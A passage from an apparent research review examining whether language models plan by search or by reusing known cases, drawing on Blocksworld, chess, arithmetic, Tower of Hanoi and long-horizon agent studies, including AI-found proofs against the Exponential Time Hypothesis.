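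The steady rate of 47 tokens fits a model that carries out a known procedure one step at a time. A search through many alternatives would need more tokens per step as the number of possible moves grew. Bohnet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the traces, in which Gemini listed the blocks above each wanted block and removed them in order. They think it more likely that Gemini simulated the changing state, but concede that it could have been repeating a pattern. They also note that Google's public interface returns only summaries of the traces. This weakens the evidence from Corrêa and colleagues too, because a model could recognise a disguised domain without that appearing in the summary.

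#### When the goals interfere

In the fourth set of problems, each tower contained two wanted blocks, so the model could no longer treat the towers separately. The shortest plan moves some of the wanted blocks straight onto the new tower, while the simple method puts them on the table first and picks them up later.

Gemini's success rate hardly changed, but only five of its 18 valid plans were as short as possible, compared with nine of 14 when each tower had one wanted block. The other 13 were between 20% and 46% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues think the model fell back on a less efficient way of clearing towers. LAMA also found five shortest plans in this set, and its plans were shorter than Gemini's on problems with eight and ten towers. On larger problems, Gemini's plans were usually shorter, and Gemini solved eight that were too large for LAMA to solve in a minute.

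This is good evidence for a general method and weaker evidence for search. A model that compared alternatives should have avoided putting blocks down only to pick them up again, at least with eight or ten towers. Yet Gemini found the shortest plans for 28 and 72 towers, so it sometimes used the better method even on very large problems.

### Where specialised solvers still lead

In practical planning, language models are usually compared with programs written for one kind of problem, which are much harder to beat than general planners. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of AstroReason-Bench, made this comparison on seven kinds of space mission planning, including scheduling satellite observations and designing groups of satellites. Five systems, each a model with software for writing and running code, had two hours per case. A separate program checked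 every plan and scored its value to the mission.

The best language-model systems beat the specialised solvers on four of the seven kinds of task and came within about three points on a fifth. They trailed on the other two, scoring 73 points to the solvers' 86 for covering a region with images, and 69 to 96 for stereo imaging, where a satellite has to photograph the same place from suitable angles. Each score is an average over only five cases, and unclear instructions caused some of the failures in stereo imaging.

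Systems often found it easier to produce a valid plan than a useful one. The systems using GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both produced valid plans in all 35 cases, but Kimi scored close to zero on stereo imaging because many of its photographs didn't form usable pairs. Weaker systems sometimes stopped as soon as a plan passed the checks, even if it achieved nothing.

The space mission systems also had tools, which Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked in the obfuscation tests. They could write a search program, run it on eight processor cores and revise it when a plan failed. Their results show how well models can build a planner, but give little evidence of whether models search in their own reasoning.

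Newer models still struggle with some planning problems that people find easy. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on spatial puzzles such as mazes and knots. On the easy planning puzzles, GPT-6 Astra averaged 81.9%, compared with 99.9% for people. It averaged 49.8% on all the planning puzzles in the main set, the highest of any model tested.

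## How performance changes with distance from known cases

One test for case reuse keeps the words and rules of a planning problem but makes the problem less similar to any the model has seen solved. Changing only the names doesn't do this, because the problem keeps the same structure as known cases. If accuracy falls as problems become less similar, that suggests case reuse, but only if the less similar problems are no harder, which is difficult to arrange.

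### A hole in the addition table

Researchers who train a model themselves can control the distance exactly. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this with addition in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They took the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, removed the 441 in which both numbers are from 40 to 60, and finetuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the rest. The model still saw each number from 40 to 60 in other sums, such as 47 + 12.

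When researchers withheld a block of neighbouring sums from GPT-2's training set, the model could still do sums near the edges of the block but failed towards the middle, leaving a hole on a map of all the pairs. When they instead chose 70% of the sums at random for training, GPT-2 got all the others right, so it had more than enough examples. Similar holes appeared wherever they put the block, and in four other tasks, including remainders and a word problem about chickens and rabbits. When they made the block half as wide, the hole disappeared, because every withheld sum then had close neighbours in the training set.

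The network's worse performance on 47 + 48 than on 27 + 28 is unusually clear evidence of case reuse, because the first sum is no harder than the second. A network that had learned to add would have done equally well on both.

Hu and colleagues then trained GPT-2 to write out column addition, one digit at a time. It did much better on large withheld blocks of sums, but still failed in smaller, triangular regions within them. For example, the model could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The second sum needs the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and every sum with that step was in the withheld block. The model had seen 4 + 4 many times in the units column, but never with a carried 1, because nothing is carried into that column.

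So models still reused cases when they wrote out the steps, but the cases were smaller. Smaller cases can be enough, as in column addition, which has only 200 different steps, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A model that knows them all can add numbers of any length. It makes little difference whether we call this following a rule or reusing 200 small cases. Hu and colleagues similarly count reasoning as rule-based if it needs a finite set of basic steps that a training set of reasonable size can cover.

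Training can easily cover one part of planning, working out the effect of a Blocksworld action, because this takes only a simple update to the state. Choosing which action to take is harder to cover, because the right choice can depend on the whole state and the goal.

The researchers also tried to teach the rule directly. They put a short Python program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to quote the relevant part at each step and update the variables. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 could add 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Llama-2-7B needed far more examples but reached 91.1% on nine-digit numbers, compared with less than 40% after training on ordinary column working. Most of the remaining errors were slips such as dropping a digit while copying a list. GPT-3.5 could already answer 46.2% of 15-digit sums directly, and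 neither model had to discover the rule.

### From cases to procedures

Nouha Dziri and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Faith and Fate* (2023). They represented each multi-step problem, such as a long multiplication, as a graph of intermediate results, and looked for parts of these graphs in the training data. Correct answers contained more parts that appeared in the training data than wrong answers did. Hu and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence, because Dziri's team did not remove those parts from the training data to see whether the answers changed.

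Hu and colleagues found holes in the accuracy of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, so the effect isn't limited to very small models. But they finetuned each model on a single narrow task, which may encourage it to rely on nearby training examples. Their results don't show what a model relies on after general training.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents often contained the answer for factual questions, but rarely did for simple mathematics problems. In mathematics, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of one type, and they often showed a procedure, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope.

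These models seem to have learned methods from worked examples, which is closer to storing rules than to copying the most similar known case. However, the estimates are approximate, and the documents were a small sample of the training data. The problems were also short calculations with a standard method, which many planning problems lack.

### Three kinds of chess position

Chess allows a similar test on commercial models whose training data is secret. The rules are the same in every position, but some positions have appeared in thousands of published games and others in none. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions:

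- **Familiar positions** had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- **Scrambled positions** came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none was in the database.
- **Random positions** had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, with only basic checks that the position was valid. Many could never arise in a real game.

The models received each position as a line of text and had to suggest one move. The chess engine Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The maximum loss was 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. The table shows the average loss. The GPT-5 figures are calculated from the averages and percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues report.

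| Model | Familiar | Scrambled | Random |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

Every model got much worse as the positions became less familiar. Gemini made illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions and 51.6% of random ones. For Claude, the rates were 2.2% and 72.0%. Even when Pleiss and colleagues left out the illegal moves, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did no better in random positions than a player choosing legal moves at random.

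Some of the decline probably reflects difficulty. The average loss also ranged from 4 to 54 across the three sets for Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained only on games against itself. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of novelty and difficulty on move quality. They put more weight on illegal moves, because the rules don't change and Leela never broke them.

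That argument is better, but it has two weaknesses. In the random positions, the player to move could be in check, which makes most moves illegal and hardly ever happens in well-known openings. Claude's figures also include answers in an invalid format, which made up 14.4% of its replies. Still, neither problem seems likely to explain why Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 51.6%. Without much written reasoning, these models clearly didn't apply the rules equally well in all positions.

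### More reasoning in strange positions

GPT-5 was the only model tested above the lowest available level of reasoning. At moderate effort, its average loss fell by 77% in familiar positions, 85% in scrambled ones and 65% in random ones. It wrote about 3,400 tokens for a familiar position, 11,800 for a scrambled one and 17,000 for a random one.

Pleiss and colleagues calculated the gain per 1,000 tokens, which was 22.5% in familiar positions but only 3.8% in random ones. They conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised.

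The conclusion depends heavily on this measure. A percentage reduction can't exceed 100, so dividing it by the length of the trace makes reasoning look less useful on any problem that needs a long trace. Measured in points, the loss fell by about 12 per 1,000 tokens in familiar positions, 36 in scrambled ones and 32 in random ones. This measure has the opposite bias, because GPT-5's loss in familiar positions could fall by at most 51 points. A model that searches should also write more when it has no remembered moves to narrow its choices, so the longer traces are no evidence against search.

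A 65% reduction on positions that nobody has played is hard to explain by recall of similar games, and it is far larger than the 6% improvement on the same positions from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. But the model may not have used the extra tokens to look many moves ahead. Every illegal move carries a penalty of 1,000 points, so a model could improve a great deal just by writing down where the pieces stand and checking that its move is legal. That would fit the four-in-a-row study, where models won more games with more reasoning although they looked less than two moves ahead on average.

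Even after writing 17,000 tokens, GPT-5 lost an average of almost 300 points per move in random chess positions, roughly the value of a knight. The losses varied almost as much as they could with that average, so most of the moves must have been fairly good, while a large minority were illegal or disastrous. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and nobody has published the same comparison for the leading models of late 2026, so we don't know how much of this gap remains.

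### A small model that solves puzzles

Another chess study, *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026), changed the training positions instead. Tang trained versions of KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters, on pairs of a position and its best move. KinGPT writes no reasoning. Tang tested it on 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate in one, two or three moves, and removed every test position from the puzzles used in training.

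| Training positions | Best move found | Legal moves |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 13.3 million from puzzles | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| 54,681 from games between versions of Stockfish | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 84.6% | 99.5% |

ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a wide range of chess texts, found the best move in only 27.9% of the same positions. KinGPT also found the first move in 70.3% of puzzles on 20 themes, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that does write out its reasoning. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

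Tang attributes the high scores of chess-trained language models largely to pattern matching. The puzzle results show that a model can find most moves in a forced mate without writing out any lookahead, but not that it reuses particular cases. A network trained on 13 million best moves could also have learned general features of mating attacks, which would be a form of lookahead stored in its weights.

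The version trained on games may have failed largely because it had less than 1% as many positions to learn from as the version trained on puzzles. Its failure therefore doesn't clearly show how badly such knowledge transfers between games and puzzles, which share the same rules. A fairer test would use equal numbers of positions from each. Tang also didn't grade the test puzzles by familiarity or vary the amount of reasoning, so the objections to the other study remain unresolved.

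### Proofs that nobody had found

A proof resembles a plan in that it leads from what is given to a goal through steps that must each be valid, and a program can check it. New mathematics is furthest from known cases because nobody has published a solution to an open problem that a model could copy.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good example because outside researchers quickly analyzed it in detail. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold. Trying every combination of n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In August 2026, the best known method for the general problem needed about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power 0.39n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. The hypothesis was that such improvements must stop somewhere, because every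 method needs at least 2 to the power cn steps for some constant c above zero.

In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI proved this false. Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n)

As n grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

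Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, an analysis written with the help of Claude models, explains how Anthropic's method works. It counts solutions by turning the formula into a network of K nodes. Each node stands for a group of conditions and has a table of the settings that satisfy them. Each pair of nodes shares a string of bits, on which their tables have to agree. If Wₐ is the table at node a, the number of solutions is

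Z = Σ Πₐ Wₐ(strings at a)

where the sum runs over all possible strings. Calculating this directly takes far too long. The algorithm replaces the requirement that certain strings agree with an exact sum of simpler terms, some of them negative. It evaluates each term in whatever order is cheapest for that term, merges groups of nodes, and repeats the process on the smaller network.

Each level of repetition squares the number of nodes, K, that the method can handle and multiplies the running-time exponent per shared bit by about 1/√2. After ℓ levels, log K is 2^ℓ times as large and the exponent per bit has fallen by a factor of √(2^ℓ). The exponent per bit is therefore proportional to 1/√log K, which produces the √log n in the running time.

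Researchers already knew how to write a count as a sum over a network, merge tables in a good order, break a sum into simpler products, and reduce a general formula to ones with fewer conditions. The new part was to give every signed term its own order and to apply the whole construction repeatedly.

Majdoddin also checked whether the new method was equivalent to an older one. With two or three tables, it does no better than breaking the sum into simple products. With four tables and N possible strings on each link, breaking up the sum and merging tables in a fixed order each take at least about N⁴ steps, while the new method takes about N^3.93. The saving is small, but it shows that combining the two older methods can take fewer steps than using either alone.

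OpenAI's system used a different method. In *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*, Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) describe its central technique as rational interpolation, which reconstructs an unknown function from its values at chosen points. They used both algorithms for a related problem.

Neither algorithm is practical. By Majdoddin's calculation, the bound in Anthropic's paper beats the best earlier methods only on formulas with more than about 2^33,858 conditions, and an improved version still needs about 2^420. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker form of the hypothesis remains plausible. But the proof matters more than the algorithm's speed as evidence about case reuse.

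### Is recombination just adaptation?

A defender of the case-based account can reply that case-based planners also combine known techniques. Prodigy/Analogy, for example, merged several old plans and interleaved their steps. Perhaps a language model retrieves a few proofs and combines them in the same way.

Some other AI proofs fit this description fairly well. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca traces the argument to three bodies of mathematics that nobody had combined in this way. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

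Henry Yuen describes an even closer connection with an earlier case. In 2016, Yuen proved that when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning them all falls as the number of copies grows. OpenAI's system proved that it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the system's proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped, then uses further techniques to get past the limits of that paper's strategy.

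No published proof can be turned into the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by adaptation in the narrow sense of renaming and making small changes to the steps. A broader definition that included every combination of known techniques would also cover most human mathematics.

A model might retrieve known techniques as cases and then combine them. But techniques can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and almost none of them leads to a proof. The model must still select a combination and make its parts fit, either by trying many or by using learned judgement about which are promising. Here, that was most of the problem. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against simple case reuse, but they don't show how much the system relied on search and how much on learned judgement.

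They also show little about how much of that work took place within one output window. For one of its proofs, OpenAI prompted the model to divide the task among up to 64 parallel agents, according to Scientific American. Such a system can search across many different ideas even if each agent pursues only its first one.

The solved problems are also a selected sample. Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in early October 2026, but that its AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. To learn how performance changes with distance, we would need to know whether the unsolved problems were further from known mathematics than the solved ones, or just harder.

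Fortnow suspects that distance from known cases limits what AI can prove. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

### Distance without the training data

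An open problem can be close to solved ones even when it looks far from them. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress on Erdős's conjecture because they believed it was true. Andrew Sutherland expects models to find easy solutions to other supposedly hard problems, because experts and students may avoid problems with that reputation.

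Sometimes a model that seems to have solved an open problem has only found an existing solution. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten of Erdős's open problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main list of those problems, pointed out that the model had found published solutions, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts. Outsiders who can't see the training data are even less likely than a model's developer to be able to distinguish retrieval from discovery.

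Finding a close match on the public web shows that a model could have reused it, but finding none doesn't show that the training data lacked one, because developers also train models on private and artificially generated problems. A program can produce millions of random chess positions or Blocksworld problems in a day, so a position no human has played may still be in a model's training data. Pleiss and colleagues argue that leaks of test problems into training data would make the gap between their sets look smaller than it is. If so, leaks don't explain the gap they found, but they could still explain a good score on a problem that seems unfamiliar.

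Even with access to the training data, researchers would have to decide what makes two problems close. In the Blocksworld experiments with chosen examples, problems with similar plans helped more than problems with similar wording. The same may be true of training data, and a search for matching text would then miss the cases that matter most. The size of a useful case can also vary. For GPT-2, it was a whole sum when the model answered directly and a single column when it wrote out the working. A sum near the middle of the withheld block, such as 51 + 48, was therefore far from known cases in the first setting and close to them in the second.

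## Making a long plan and carrying it out

A network that knows all 200 steps of a long column addition can still get the sum wrong by writing one wrong digit. Similarly, a model may know how to solve a planning problem and still write one illegal move among a thousand correct ones. A benchmark that counts valid plans gives this model the same score as one that doesn't know how to start, so its results don't distinguish failing to find a plan from failing to write it out correctly.

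### A long answer that needs no search

The Tower of Hanoi makes the difference easy to see. To move n discs from peg A to peg C:

1. Move the top n − 1 discs from A to B.
2. Move the largest disc from A to C.
3. Move the n − 1 discs from B to C.

Steps 1 and 3 are smaller copies of the same puzzle, so the rule applies to them in turn until only single discs are left. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and

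M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

Anyone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can solve it without searching. In one version, which requires no record of the subproblems, the player moves the smallest disc on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs. On the remaining turns, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc alone. Because the rule stores the lookahead, a model can write out the ten-disc solution in about 10,000 tokens, at about ten tokens per move. With a million tokens, a complete search would reach a depth of only seven moves if every state allowed four moves.

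### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that they had tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary, and that the models failed completely beyond a certain size.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
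| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs and a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning trace, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of different sizes. Each model could write up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs.

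Models wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but wrote fewer near the size where they began to fail, even though they were well below their output limits. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini. Models given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

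### Which findings survive

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post explaining that the reply was meant as satire. Some of the reply's objections were still sound.

One objection was that the models ran out of output tokens. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles in a revised version, but Lawsen concedes that most of the failures had come before the token limit became a problem. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle, and no answer reached the limit.

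Lawsen's fallback argument is that models stop early because they expect the answer to be too long. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some unfinished answers, but not a wrong move a sixth of the way through. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the idea by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. It also used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard, even though each request needed only a short answer.

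The objection to River Crossing was stronger. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues had originally marked models wrong for not solving it. They now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and point out that most of the models they tested already failed at three.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better in the tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, although those solutions are far shorter. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time, so the solver only has to repeat a pattern. That pattern doesn't work with the smaller boat, so the solver has to figure out which people can safely be left together.

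Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They almost always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They are probably right, and a remembered program would be a plain example of case reuse. But the models would then already have had a complete method for the Tower of Hanoi, so their failure to write out the moves can't show that they were unable to find a plan.

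### Small errors over many moves

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one wrong move ruins the answer, the chance of a flawless run of T moves is pᵀ.

| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

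A model that gets a steady 1% of moves wrong would do well with five discs and almost always fail with eight or more. On a graph, its success rate would seem to collapse suddenly, though the model is no worse at any single move. Shojaee and colleagues report first errors around move 40 with eight discs and within about 100 moves with ten, which would fit an error rate of 1% or 2%.

The random choice of tokens doesn't cause the failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disc puzzles with random choice, but failed at eight discs when it always chose its most probable token. However, a model's most probable token can also be wrong, and these errors add up in the same way.

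A steady error rate doesn't explain all of these results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve, so its accuracy seems to have depended on the size of the puzzle. A steady error rate explains the River Crossing results even less well. A model would have to get about a quarter of its crossings wrong to have only a 5% chance of getting 11 right, so those models evidently lacked a working method for that puzzle.

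Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them. That supports the view that models reuse past cases, because Claude nearly always solved the familiar five-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. But River Crossing also requires more checking at each step, and the study didn't separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty.

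The failures on short puzzles and the drop in reasoning effort are therefore valid findings about the models of early 2025, but they don't establish a fixed limit. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a valid Blocksworld plan of more than 700 steps.

### Following a plan that someone else made

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the prompt supplied the plan by naming a word, and the model only had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

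Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no additional knowledge and no search.

Errors also became more frequent as the record grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at that point if the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. A model trained to continue text tends to make more mistakes when the text already contains many, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

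The reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the software may have helped by removing their old reasoning from the record. Removing earlier turns also helped models without reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues then put many words into one prompt and measured how many a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered immediately managed no more than about six. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one.

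| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

When a model adds numbers, a long output helps a lot because it gives the model space to carry out known steps one after another, without looking ahead. Better scores on long planning problems could have the same cause. But adding numbers is easier than most real tasks, and a model can do the additions in any order, while the moves of a plan depend on each other.

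### A million moves in short contexts

If old errors cause new ones, it may be better not to show them to the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Their system, MAKER, sends GPT-4.1 mini a fresh query for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the software puts into the next prompt. *LEAD* (2026), which tests single-step queries on the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, calls the method atomic decomposition.

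GPT-4.1 mini still made an error about once in 1,000 steps, which would mean around a thousand errors in the full solution. MAKER therefore asks for each step at least three times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. If all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

With p = 0.999, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so the chance of making all 1,048,575 moves without an error is about 99.9%. Longer plans need only slightly more votes per step, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the plan's length.

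The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some steps were harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of the longer answers were wrong, so a long answer was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The run finished without a wrong move.

This is a striking result about execution, but GPT-4.1 mini didn't have to find the plan. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the strategy into every prompt, choosing the one that language models most often suggest for this puzzle. They say the design separates execution from insight. Short prompts alone also weren't enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at eight discs when it gave a few moves at a time without voting.

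*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) puts the strategy into the network instead. Its system, Chain of Computation, combines a very small transformer with an external memory. In one version, the memory is a stack, a list in which the software adds and removes items only at the top. For three discs, the stack starts with one instruction, to move all three from A to C. The network replaces it with three others: move two discs from A to B, move disc 3 from A to C, and move two discs from B to C. The software then gives the network the top instruction, and the process repeats until the stack is empty.

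With 20 discs, this rule never leaves more than 39 instructions on the stack, even though the finished plan has over a million moves. The network's input is only one instruction at a time. With up to 20 discs and six ways to choose a starting and a target peg, there are at most 120 different instructions to break down, so a small set of steps covers many problems, as with column addition. After training with 15% of the distinct instructions left out, the network solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 discs.

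In another version, the network also had to calculate where in the memory to find the next instruction. It solved 92% of puzzles with up to 15 discs when training left out 5% of the instructions, and 41% when training left out half. Most of the failures came from errors in this calculation rather than from choosing the wrong next step of the plan.

The same design can also search. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained a network to list the positions that someone in a maze could reach next, while a stack stored the positions still to explore. Together they carried out a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before going back to try another. They completed 449 of 450 searches in new mazes, looking at an average of 242 positions in the largest ones. Qwen3.5-9B, which is 778 times as large but had no training on this task, completed none when it replaced the network. This is search in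 the strict sense, although the researchers supplied the algorithm and the stack handled the backtracking. A search evidently has to store its unexplored options somewhere, but it can store them outside the context window.

| System | Where the method is | Where the current state or remaining steps are | What the model does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One long reply | In the model, or in the prompt | In the reply | Writes every move |
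| Lawsen's program | In the program | In the computer that runs it | Writes the program once |
| MAKER | In the prompt | In software between queries | Makes one move per query |
| Chain of Computation | In the trained network | In the external memory | Breaks down one instruction at a time |

### Agents that work for days

Software agents also keep much of their work outside the context window. In an agent, a language model repeatedly writes commands, other software runs them, and the results go back into the model's context. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks such agents can complete by how long the tasks take a human expert.

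Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. For each model, METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b × log t − a))

where t is the human time and a and b are fitted to the results. The model's time horizon is the t at which it succeeds half the time, which is exp(a/b).

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours, up from about five for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few long enough tasks. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about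 a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

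An agent that works for that long can produce more text than its model can take in. If 400 commands and their results average 5,000 tokens each, the record comes to 2 million tokens, twice the context window of most leading models. Before the window is full, the software can ask the model for a summary and start a new context from it. The agent can also write notes to a file, such as a list of remaining steps, and read them later. The program it is working on is also a record of what it has done. But summaries can leave out something important, as Futuhi and Sturtevant point out. If a summary doesn't mention that an approach has failed, the agent may try it again.

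Feedback helps in a different way, by letting an agent correct errors before they spoil later work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but tests catch 99% of the mistakes and the agent fixes them. Only one step in 10,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the chance of getting through 1,023 steps without one rises from almost zero to 90%.

METR's update also included tasks with less clear feedback, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. Developers also find it harder to use reinforcement learning when success can't be checked automatically, so the models' weakness may come from their training as well as from the unclear feedback during the task.

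A model can have a time horizon of a week without looking a week ahead. Someone updating a thousand files by hand might need a week but never think beyond the next file, while a chess player might calculate ten moves ahead in a minute. An agent can finish a long project by choosing one sensible step at a time and using tests to detect mistakes.

The horizon can also grow without any improvement in planning. By the formula in Sinha and colleagues, a model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of completing

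H = ln 0.5 / ln p

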